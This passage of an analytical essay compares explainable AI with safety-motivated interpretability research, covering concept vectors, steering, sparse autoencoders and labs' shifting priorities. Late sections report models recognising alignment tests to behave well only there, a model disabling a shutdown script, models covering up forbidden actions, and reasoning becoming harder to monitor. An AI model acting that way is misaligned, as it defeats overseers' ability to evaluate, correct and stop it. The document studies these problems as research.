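Omitting forum-based work distorts the older figures most. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only three works on mechanistic interpretability from 2022 in Web of Science, which does not cover blogs or forums. Elhage and colleagues published their 2021 paper on transformer circuits as a web article on an Anthropic site, so a count of journals and conference proceedings would miss one of the field's founding works. The rise from three works in 2022 to 23 in 2024 probably exaggerates the field's growth, because part of it came from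 people already active in the field who had begun to submit papers.

Even with the blogs included, the answer depends on what counts as mechanistic. The 13,000 studies in *Mechanist* include work that describes similar mechanisms in other terms. Jacovi's main search required two matches from a list of keywords, so it would have missed an abstract whose only relevant phrase was "mechanistic interpretability". *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis of 55,794 conference papers, treats interpretability as a branch of AI safety and puts explainable AI in a separate class with truthfulness and reliability. Its counts cannot show whether the fields are separate, because its classification assumes that they are.

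### Whether venues or aims came first

Separate venues may be a result of different aims rather than a cause of the split. People who feared an AI catastrophe met on forums partly because academics considered the subject fringe. They also had reason to avoid journals, because they expected powerful AI soon and worried about helping to build it. Researchers who want to help doctors or loan applicants have good reason to present their work to specialists in how people use computers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a similar pattern between AI safety and AI ethics. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other, and a handful of authors provided most of the links between them. Those fields also differ in both aims and social circles, so the figure doesn't show which difference caused the other.

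If venues and networks caused the gap, researchers should overlook useful work from outside their circle, and their methods should depend heavily on who trained them. Bringing the groups into the same conferences should make their methods and citations more alike, even if their aims don't change. If different aims came first and led the groups to separate venues, researchers should find useful work wherever it appears, and those whose aims change should move to other venues. Sharing a conference would make little difference, because neither group would have much use for the other's results.

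The history of NLP interpretability supports the first direction. Safety researchers could have used its probes and causal experiments, and later used such methods, but for years many of them did not know about the earlier work. Their aims also played a part, because fear of catastrophe brought many of them into the field from outside NLP.

Isolation is a much weaker explanation for the break with saliency methods, because Olah already knew the research he was setting his work apart from. He came from the same Google group as most of the researchers who developed the sanity checks, and he first presented the ideas behind circuits to an explainable AI audience.

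## The view that both fields use the same methods under different names

NLP researchers complained that safety researchers had reinvented their tools. If the same is true of explainable AI, much of the gap between the fields may be a difference in vocabulary. Comparing the methods' exact formulas is one way to check. Network dissection and concept activation vectors came from research on image classifiers, while steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are now standard in safety-motivated work on language models. All four relate a network's activations to concepts that people can understand.

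### Matching units to labelled concepts

To score a unit in network dissection, Bau and colleagues run labelled pictures through the network and find the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. In each picture, *M* is the area where the unit exceeds that level, and *L* is the area that people labelled as, say, "lamp". The score is the intersection over union, with both areas summed over the pictures:

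IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. Two areas of 100 pixels each would pass with only 8 pixels in common, since 8/192 is just over 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold and notes that only a small fraction of units reached it, even in the network with the best results.

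The formula itself keeps some scores low. If sky covers 5% of the total area of the pictures, a unit that responds only to sky can score at most about 0.1, because *M* covers just 0.5% of that area. Bau and colleagues also found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged. They then showed raters the units in one network's last convolutional layer that other people had found interpretable. The raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans.

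More seriously, a high score doesn't show what the unit does. A unit could be active wherever there is a dog and still have no effect on whether the network answers "dog".

### The derivative and the push

Concept activation vectors address that problem by including the network's output. Let *h* be the activations at some layer for one input, and let *S*(*h*) be the score that the rest of the network computes from them for a class such as "zebra". Kim and colleagues find the direction for stripes with a linear classifier. The concept activation vector *v* has length 1 and is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The network's sensitivity to stripes on this input is the derivative of the class score along *v*:

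lim(ε→0) [*S*(*h* + ε*v*) − *S*(*h*)] / ε = ∇*S*(*h*) · *v*

The single number that the method returns, called the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), is then

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with ∇*S*(*h*) · *v* > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8, however large or small the derivatives are. *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that TCAV uses only the sign because nobody knows in advance what size of derivative to expect, and that the size does not measure how much the concept contributed to the decision. Any set of pictures, even a random set, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with fresh random examples and reject concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

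Steering replaces the activations with shifted ones while the model is running:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed *v* from a single pair of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added this love vector, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult wrote instead that the person was beautiful. In GPT-2-XL, an early language model, a wedding vector added at the best layer raised the share of generated texts that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

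The CAV derivative is the first-order effect of steering. For a small push,

*S*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *S*(*h*) + α ∇*S*(*h*) · *v*

Suppose a layer has two activations, *h* = (1, 2), the score's gradient is (0.5, −1), and the concept direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The score's derivative along *v* is 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.5, so TCAV would count this input as one where the concept lowers the score. Steering with α = 2 moves the activations to (2.2, 3.6) and changes the score by about 2 × −0.5 = −1.

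The approximation gets worse as the push gets stronger. Suppose the slope along *v* rises by 0.4 for every unit the activations move. The true change is then −0.5α + 0.2α², which is −0.2 at α = 2 and +1.2 at α = 4. A strong enough push therefore raises the score, although the derivative predicts a decrease. In a language model, where *S* might be the score of one possible next token, the derivative is even less informative about a whole reply.

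Mechanistic researchers rely on the same approximation. Activation patching is slow when there are many components to test. Attribution patching is a faster substitute that multiplies the difference between the activations in two runs of the model by the gradient. This is the first-order formula with that difference in place of α*v*. Sharkey and colleagues report that such shortcuts work well in practice but caution that it is still unclear how good the approximation is.

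### Two ways to find a direction

A steering vector need not come from a difference between prompts. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) lists logistic regression among the ways to compute one. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so a vector computed this way is a concept activation vector in all but name. The most common method now is the difference in means. In the version that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes, researchers pair each of *n* questions with one answer that shows a behaviour and one that does not:

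*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*h*(question, answer with the behaviour) − *h*(question, answer without it)]

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two activations, and the same random noise disturbs both. A classifier can cancel the noise by subtracting the second activation from the first, so it learns the direction (1, −1). The difference in means averages out the noise and gives (1, 0), the change the concept makes. If the network's score depends only on the second activation, the concept has no effect on the score, but the derivative along the classifier's direction is not zero.

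*Navigating Neural Space* (2022), a paper on explainability, reports that concept vectors from a widely used kind of classifier can produce arbitrary TCAV scores because they diverge from the true concept direction. This also matters to anyone who steers a model with a classifier's vector. The difference in means has a weakness too, since it works best when activations with and without the behaviour form two distinct clusters. If the individual differences point in many directions, their average may describe few of them.

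The two methods also share vocabulary. *Steering Awareness* (2025) calls the direction it adds a "concept vector". *From Weights to Activations* (2026) divides steering into choosing a concept, computing its direction and adding that direction to the activations. TCAV begins with the same first two steps. *CEBaB* (2022) adapted TCAV to estimate how concepts affect a text model's output.

Kim et al. and Turner et al. both cite earlier work on arithmetic with word vectors and on image generators, where adding a direction can, for example, make a face smile. But Turner et al. don't discuss concept activation vectors in their related work section, although these were almost six years old by then. Different names for the methods could explain the omission, but separate networks of researchers could explain it equally well.

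### Sparse autoencoders and concept discovery in vision

Concept activation vectors and most steering vectors require someone to supply examples of a concept. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from unlabelled activations. In the form that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out, it first computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector *x*, then rebuilds *x* from the features:

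*z* = σ(*W*ᵀ(*x* − *b*₀) + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*₀

Each column of *D* is a feature direction of length 1, and each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature. Training sets *W*, *D* and the offsets *b* and *b*₀. The function σ typically turns negative values into zero. The usual loss is

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Some designs drop the second term and instead allow at most *K* features to be active at once.

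Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild *x* = (1.2, 1.6) from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 of the third alone. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the third feature, so training favours the third. This is how an autoencoder can learn more features than the layer has activations. Any column of *D* can serve as *v*, for steering or for a TCAV-style derivative.

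Explainable AI researchers had already automated the search for concepts in image classifiers. ACE, from 2019, cuts images of one class into segments of several sizes, runs the segments through the network and clusters their activations. It uses the centre of each cluster as a concept activation vector and ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores. CRAFT, from 2023, uses matrix factorisation instead of clustering.

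Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these methods and sparse autoencoders solve one problem under different constraints. Put the activations for many pictures into the rows of a matrix *A*, the concept directions into the columns of *V*, and the amount of each concept in each picture into *U*. The task is to find *U* and *V* that minimise the squared error

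‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖²

| Method | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (ACE) | Each row of *U* contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Every item has exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis | The columns of *V* are perpendicular | The error is as small as possible |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (CRAFT) | *U* and *V* contain no negative numbers | Concepts can only add up, so they tend to be parts of things |
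| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes *U* from *A*, with at most *K* non-zero entries per row | Every item has a few concepts |

Fel and colleagues compared principal component analysis, non-negative factorisation and clustering on image classifiers. In ResNet50, the relative error in rebuilding the activations was 0.54 for principal component analysis, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for clustering. When they extracted concepts from different subsets of the pictures, the variation between results was 0.38, 0.14 and 0.08 respectively. Principal component analysis was therefore the most accurate but the least consistent about which concepts it found. They chose non-negative factorisation as the best compromise.

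They could use these concepts to explain particular mistakes. The network recognised lemons mainly by the texture of the peel, which is why it labelled an orange as a lemon. When it relied most on a pile of round yellow objects, it was right only 40% of the time.

A concept can be present in the activations without affecting the answer, as grass may be in a picture of a St Bernard. Fel and colleagues therefore applied saliency methods to concepts instead of pixels. The simplest of these methods, the gradient, is the derivative that TCAV uses. In the last layer before the output, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the first-order formula is exact. Fel and colleagues proved that four attribution methods other than the gradient rank concepts optimally in that layer, when judged by removing or adding concepts one at a time. The gradient gives the effect of adding a unit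 of a concept, such as peel texture, regardless of how much of it the picture already contains.

Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders within this framework. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* credits Fel and colleagues with formally stating the problem, and *Archetypal SAE* (2025) applies the method to concept extraction in large vision models. The mathematics predates both fields' use of it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites a signal-processing method from 1993 and a 2013 paper on autoencoders that keep only *K* units active. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers in the circuits tradition had also used non-negative matrix factorisation on networks' activations.

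Safety researchers moved away from principal component analysis and matrix factorisation because these methods can't find more directions than a layer has activations, and the researchers believed that networks store more features than that. ACE and CRAFT partly avoid this limit by making a separate list of concepts for each class, since the combined lists can contain more concepts than the layer has activations. A language model has no such classes, so an autoencoder has to learn all of the layer's features together.

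Concept discovery is ambiguous in both fields because different sets of concepts can account for the same activations. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point to evidence that training one autoencoder design twice on the same data, with different random starting points, can yield very different concepts. More data may not help. If the true concepts are independent and normally distributed, for example, rotating them produces exactly the same distribution of activations, so the data cannot distinguish the true set from the rotated ones. Researchers must add an assumption, such as sparsity. Squires and Ravikumar prove a general theorem about when such assumptions determine the concepts, and it covers several older methods as special cases.

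### Attribution to inputs, training data and components

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a broader claim. They argue that researchers have developed similar methods separately, under different terms, for scoring three kinds of thing: features of the input, examples in the training data, and components of the network. The scores differ in what they describe, but the techniques for computing them are largely the same:

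| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove something and observe the output | Cover part of a picture | Retrain the model without one example | Activation patching |
| Compute a gradient | Saliency maps | Influence functions, which estimate the effect of retraining | Attribution patching |
| Fit a weighted sum to many trials | LIME | Datamodels, fitted to models trained on different subsets | COAR, which predicts the effect of removing components |

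Zhang and colleagues see the gaps in their fuller version of this table as research ideas. For example, second derivatives appear under input features and training data but not under components. Applied to components, they would capture the kind of curvature that made the steering example go wrong.

However, the grouping is very broad. Experimenters in most sciences remove something to see what changes, so sharing that technique doesn't make two fields the same. Methods in the same row can also differ greatly in practice. Covering part of a picture takes one more run of the model, whereas leaving out a training example means training the model again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the three groups compute gradients for different purposes, and that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, fall outside their categories.

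A score also doesn't tell circuit researchers much of what they want to know. Attribution patching might identify the two attention heads that let a model continue ABABA, but it would not reveal what each head does. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into components, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions. Attribution helps with all three steps but doesn't supply the descriptions. The argument that the two fields use the same methods under different names is therefore much weaker for circuit analysis than for concept directions.

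### Superposition and disentanglement

Stephen Casper, who had criticised safety researchers for ignoring outside work, made the sharpest argument about renaming. In his 2023 blog posts, he argued that their research on "polysemanticity" and "superposition" was less novel than it seemed, because other researchers had long studied "entangled" representations. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. An entangled representation mixes the factors that explain the data instead of giving each factor its own variable.

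Casper traced "entanglement" in deep learning to a 2012 paper by Bengio and colleagues. He also found both "polysemous" and "superposition" in a 2016 paper on words with several meanings, and a 1989 paper that considered how a network could represent more concepts than it has dimensions, under the name "distributed coding". In 2020, Olah and colleagues had acknowledged that polysemantic neurons were essentially the problem studied in the disentangling literature, but they cited none of it. They added that this literature tended to focus on known features in generative models.

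Casper accepted that most disentanglement papers studied autoencoders but didn't see why that mattered. He could have cited network dissection as a counterexample. Bau and colleagues had presented it three years before the first circuits article as a way to measure how disentangled an ordinary image classifier's units were. Casper acknowledged that a 2022 Anthropic paper on superposition discussed earlier research much more thoroughly.

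He also noted that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, already used a form of competition between neurons in a layer, before Anthropic's researchers designed an activation function that makes them compete. He thought that "contrast-consistent search", a method for finding a direction that separates true statements from false ones, was a kind of probe and should have been named as one. He considered detecting deception almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans.

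Some readers of the posts agreed, and one suggested that safety researchers had also overlooked closely related work on causal explanations of networks. Others objected. One thought that "reinventing" and "renaming" were far too strong for some of the similarities Casper described, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms could prove useful in ways that are hard to predict. Another defended reinvention as valuable in itself, and Casper replied that he didn't know of a good argument for that. A third denied that deception was basically a trojan problem. A trojan makes a model behave very differently when a trigger appears, whereas deception depends on how the model reasons and may not change its behaviour as visibly.

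The formulas only partly support Casper on superposition. If two neurons represent two features and each neuron responds to both, the representation is entangled, but a rotation can give each feature its own variable as long as the feature directions are perpendicular. With three features in two neurons, no rotation can do this, because there are only two variables to assign. Superposition is the second case, so it is narrower than entanglement and calls for a different remedy, such as a dictionary with more directions than neurons. But if Casper's reading of the 1989 paper is right, the narrower idea was not new either.

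Polysemanticity is much closer to a simple change of name. Squires and Ravikumar switch from "entangled" to "polysemantic" within a paragraph when describing the problem that concept extraction is meant to solve. Sparse coding also had a history in NLP interpretability, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list papers from 2018 onwards.

Casper suspected that the new terms had isolated a generation of researchers from earlier work. Someone who searches only for "superposition" will miss a paper that uses "disentanglement", so different terms can keep researchers apart even if the difference began by accident. It is less clear that the terms started the separation, because Olah and colleagues knew about the older term and chose not to pursue the literature behind it.

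### Differences that remain

Some methods start from a concept that a person has chosen, and others produce concepts for a person to interpret. This distinction matters a great deal for finding hidden objectives, because an analyst may not think to test for them. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, with Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Image models have learned to identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them, which an analyst testing for fins and scales would miss.

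But both fields use both chosen and discovered concepts. Network dissection, TCAV and most steering use concepts that people choose, while ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders discover them. What these methods discover also depends on human choices, such as the training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them.

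Methods for measuring a model and methods for changing it also overlap. Kim and colleagues wanted to measure how much a concept mattered, while Turner and colleagues wanted to control what a model wrote and bring out abilities that prompts might not reach. Yet Kim and colleagues describe TCAV as a perturbation method, and *Navigating Neural Space* tests concept vectors in a procedure for correcting image models. Conversely, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses steering to measure how sensitive a language model is to concepts such as gender. This overlap doesn't show whether any of these tools helps an auditor find a hidden flaw, and the internal tools in AuditBench did poorly at that.

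The contrast in scale is greater. Fel and colleagues compared their methods on ten classes of pictures, and a person could look through the main concepts for each class in a few minutes. Sharkey and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million features, far too many for people to examine by hand. Those features still left out a lot. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

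## Cases that tell the explanations apart

User-facing explainable AI and safety-motivated interpretability differ in goals, models, standards of evidence, venues and vocabulary, so comparing only those two fields can't show which difference caused the split. Comparing groups that share some of the suspected causes but differ in others can help. For example, if two groups study the same models but work in different ways, the choice of models can't fully explain why their work differs.

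| Group | Goal | Model | Evaluation | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision circuits work | Understand networks, partly to catch flaws before deployment | Image classifiers | Whether experiments on neurons and weights bear out a claim | Distill, an online journal |
| NLP interpretability | Curiosity, better tools, social responsibility | Language models | Probes compared with baselines, causal interventions | NLP conferences and the BlackboxNLP workshop |
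| Developer-oriented XAI | Find and fix a model's faults, or learn from a good model | Image classifiers at first, later also language models | Whether an explanation is faithful and leads to a correction | Machine-learning and vision conferences, science journals |
| User-oriented XAI | Let people trust, question or contest a decision | Classifiers, including those that score people | Whether users understand or decide better, though most papers don't test this | Conferences on human-computer interaction and fairness, medical and legal journals |

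No two rows differ in only one column. The vision circuits work and developer-oriented XAI come closest, since both began with image classifiers and aimed for explanations that accurately described the model.

### Two cultures within explainable AI

The two rows for explainable AI follow Biecek and Samek, who argued in 2024 that the field was in crisis because people with incompatible goals were working under one name. They called the two cultures BLUE XAI and RED XAI, after the blue teams that defend computer systems and the red teams that attack them to find weaknesses.

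BLUE XAI serves people who use a model or receive its decisions, such as bank customers or patients. They read explanations once the model is in use, and most have no technical training, so the explanations have to be simple. Biecek and Samek associate BLUE XAI with responsible use, law, trust and ethics. RED XAI serves people who build, audit and repair models. They read explanations mostly during training, to study data, explore models and find bugs. These explanations can be complicated, as long as they reflect how the model works and help the reader act.

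Biecek and Samek illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that estimates people's risk of dying from Covid-19 and helps decide who gets a vaccine first. A patient or doctor wants to know whether to trust the estimate. A developer wants to find the model's mistakes, and might also use it to learn about a disease that is still new.

Most of the highly cited reviews from 2023 that Biecek and Samek examined were about trust, users' rights and lay readers, and only a couple concentrated on finding flaws. Biecek and Samek discuss about a dozen reviews, too few to measure the balance of the field. They also suspect that the published literature understates RED XAI, because companies may not publish tools that improve their models.

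The two cultures are a deliberate simplification, and some work belongs to both. Biecek and Samek assign the LIME paper to RED XAI because of its well-known example of a misclassified husky, although the same paper shows LIME helping a doctor judge a diagnosis. They suggest the label "purple" for methods that suit both developers and users, such as SHAP, another saliency method.

This case counts against the idea that different names and venues are enough to explain the divergence. Both cultures call their work explainable AI and submit it to some of the same conferences, yet they don't share a standard for judging it. Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers at these conferences judge tools for developers by standards meant for tools for the public.

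### The horse classifier and the rifle game

The best-known example of explanation for developers comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The researchers studied an image classifier that was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and recognised horses well in test pictures.

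The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that passes the class score back towards the input, dividing it at each step among the parts that contributed. In some horse pictures, the method assigned much of the relevance to a copyright tag near the edge. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer labelled the picture "horse", and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled that picture "horse".

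Ordinary testing had missed the flaw because the test pictures also carried the tag. To avoid inspecting every map by hand, the researchers automatically grouped similar maps, which brought together pictures the classifier handled in the same way. Some groups showed horses with riders, others had the tag, and another showed hurdles and other signs of riding.

The researchers in this case wanted to know whether a model that passed its tests had learned the right thing, which is close to what a safety researcher wants to know, and nobody was contesting a decision. The case therefore rules out the simplest version of the explanation based on goals, in which explainable AI informs users and only safety researchers look for hidden flaws.

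In the same year, Olah's team at OpenAI played its auditing game, with planted flaws such as the false rifle label. Both teams were looking for flaws in image classifiers, but Olah's team inspected neurons while the other grouped saliency maps. Olah's distrust of saliency maps and the teams' separate circles explain that difference better than their goals or models do.

The match is imperfect, though. The horse classifier was an older type of model without the layers of learned neurons that circuit analysis requires, although Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied their method to neural networks. Olah's team had more capable future systems in mind. A saliency map could expose the tag only because the tag was in the picture, so the same method would have been much less useful for the assistant that added chocolate to an omelette.

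### Bau and Kim after image classifiers

David Bau and Been Kim both became known for methods of interpreting image classifiers and later worked on language models. Their careers show how much researchers' approaches change with the kind of model they study.

Bau's network dissection could show that a unit matched a concept, but not that the unit affected the network's output. In 2018 work, Bau and other researchers switched off units in an image generator and made trees disappear from its pictures. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model a prompt whose completion required a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and added noise to the numbers that represented "Space Needle" until the model could no longer give the answer. They then restored the original activations in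 one place at a time to see where doing so brought the answer back. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect.

To change a fact, they edited a weight matrix *W* in one of those layers. When the model processes the subject, the matrix receives a vector *k* and returns *Wk*. The researchers chose an output *v* that would lead to a different answer and replaced *W* with a matrix *W′* such that

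*W′k* = *v*

while changing the outputs for other subjects as little as possible. In this way they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

This paper belongs to several literatures. One of its authors, Yonatan Belinkov, is an NLP interpretability researcher. Biecek and Samek give it as an example of how RED XAI could deal with large language models, because knowing where a model stores a fact might make it possible to remove the fact. Bau later worked with researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind on the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues.

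With Wattenberg and others, Kim studied what the game-playing system AlphaZero had learned about chess, work that Biecek and Samek cite as an example of explanation used for discovery. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun tested an assumption behind the fact-editing work, that the layer where the restoration experiment locates a fact is the best one to edit. They found that the experiment's results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best. Kim was thus working on the same models as Bau and checking the same methods.

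In 2025, Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues proposed agentic interpretability, in which a language model explains itself in conversation. The model estimates what the user already understands and helps the user understand the model. The researchers acknowledged that the method is less suitable for high-stakes safety work when the model might be deceptive, because it depends on the model's cooperation.

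That restriction is good evidence for the explanation from goals. Kim and Nanda both worked at Google DeepMind, studied language models and wrote the paper together, so neither social distance nor a difference in the models they studied can explain it. A method designed to teach people differs from one designed to catch a deceiver, even when both interest the same researchers. Labels don't reflect this difference well. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) names Kim among the people doing "pragmatic" interpretability for safety, and lists agentic interpretability among the results of that work.

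The two careers rule out the idea that the change from images to language forced a break in approach. Bau kept locating things inside networks and intervening on them, and Kim kept asking how people could learn from models. But these are two prominent people, chosen here because they made the transition, and both were studying activations before they turned to language. Their success doesn't show that someone who had spent years on saliency maps for loan applicants could have made the transition as easily.

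### Google DeepMind gives up on full reverse engineering

Since 2023, the two groups have increasingly studied the same models and published at the same conferences. If they had been kept apart by using different models or venues, their methods and citations should now be growing more alike. Some difference should remain, even among researchers who share models and conferences, if the cause was different goals.

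Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also required little compute, and that the team was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025) found that simple methods could achieve similar results on other tasks for which sparse autoencoders had looked promising, such as identifying spurious correlations and low-quality data.

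A linear probe of this kind computes the probability

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the model's activations, training sets *w* and *b*, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direction *w* is the kind of direction that Kim used as a concept activation vector in 2017, and NLP researchers had been training probes even earlier. A leading safety team had spent a year on a more elaborate method and then found that a tool long familiar to both of the other fields worked better.

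In December 2025 the team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up the complete reverse engineering of networks as its main ambition. Its purpose was now to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well by whatever means worked. Each project should have a "North Star" (a goal that would contribute directly to that purpose) and a "proxy task" (one that gives measurable feedback on today's models).

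Their leading example came from Anthropic's existing alignment tests, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, sparse autoencoders did not beat this simpler technique, despite the effort put into them. They still considered sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, including hidden goals.

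The team also gave up the idea that interpretability requires looking inside a model. In one experiment, a model solving mathematics problems learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The researchers stopped there because they had planned to try more sophisticated methods only if simple ones failed.

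Some readers disliked the change. One argued that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that demanding a path to impact steers researchers away from important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accepted that undirected research sometimes produces the largest breakthroughs, and said their own team disagreed about how much of it to do. But they still expected the field to do too much of it, because researchers enjoy it.

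The team kept its safety goal while changing its tools and its standard of success, so the goal cannot have required sparse autoencoders or circuits. Its new standard, whether a technique helps with a real task, resembles the one that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. This looks like the convergence predicted by the explanations based on models and venues, but the team attributed the change to disappointing results and rapid progress in AI, which are not part of either explanation. Personal influence may also have played a part, since the team thanked Bau and Wattenberg for comments on drafts and credited Kim, Casper and the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts, among others, with making the same points earlier.

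The team's research topics changed much less. Detecting harmful intent, suppressing a model's awareness of tests and finding out why it resists shutdown are all tasks for people responsible for a model, and none of them explains a decision to the person it affects.

### Six orientations in one survey

By November 2026, researchers from several of these groups could write a single survey. The authors of *Understanding AI from the Inside* include Naomi Saphra and other NLP academics as well as people from organisations concerned with AI safety. They describe the term "mechanistic interpretability" as one under which scattered communities have increasingly converged. Within the field they distinguish six orientations, by which they mean research programmes with their own goals and assumptions:

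| Orientation | Aim | Typical tools | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety measures without full understanding | Steering vectors, probes, behavioural tests | Medium |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account of a model | Circuit discovery, with increasingly strict tests | High |
| Developmental | An account of how mechanisms form during training | Mathematical theories of learning | Unknown |
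| Across time | Predicting and controlling behaviour through training | Tracking a model during training, changing its data | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Training models to report on their own workings | Low |
| Automated | Analysis on a scale beyond human effort | Sparse autoencoders, AI agents | Low |

The last column contains the authors' judgements rather than measurements. Their choice to compare methods on this point is still informative, because a bank choosing how to explain loan decisions would have little reason to ask whether its model might be lying.

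Their advice on choosing an orientation bears on the explanation from goals. For general users who want accessible explanations, they recommend introspective methods as the most convenient, because anyone can ask a chat assistant a follow-up question without access to its activations. For researchers who want a long-term guarantee against harmful behaviour, they recommend the ambitious orientation. They warn that a model's own report cannot establish that it has no hidden objective, and they consider introspective methods one of the two approaches least able to withstand deception.

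Different goals lead to different methods here even though the models, the authors and the name of the field are the same. That makes this the clearest comparison available, but it compares recommendations rather than what researchers do. The survey is also explicitly about AI safety, so its authors would naturally emphasize deception.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, which directly continued the circuits work, kept fully understanding models as its main aim for longer than Google DeepMind's team did. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Producing a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

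Lindsey's reasons come from the behaviour of recent models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of a predecessor. If models do more of their thinking silently, people who read only the text will miss more. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did.

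The team's tools have come to resemble explanations for users. Lindsey reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic describes one such method, natural language autoencoders, as turning Claude's thoughts into something people can read. A few sentences of plain English would also suit a bank customer, but the team wants them so it can catch what the model left out of its own account. Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

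Anthropic's change supports the explanation from goals but also complicates it. As the models changed, the team moved closer to its safety goal and changed its methods accordingly. But Lindsey also lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment as a growing need. Once a model has harmed somebody outside the company, investigators have to explain a single action to non-experts, which is a traditional task of explainable AI.

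### Sharing a room without sharing a goal

In August 2025, Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, held a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the field's next five years. If the main obstacle had been that researchers worked in separate circles, such meetings should have reduced the differences. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper written for the meeting, suggests that they have not.

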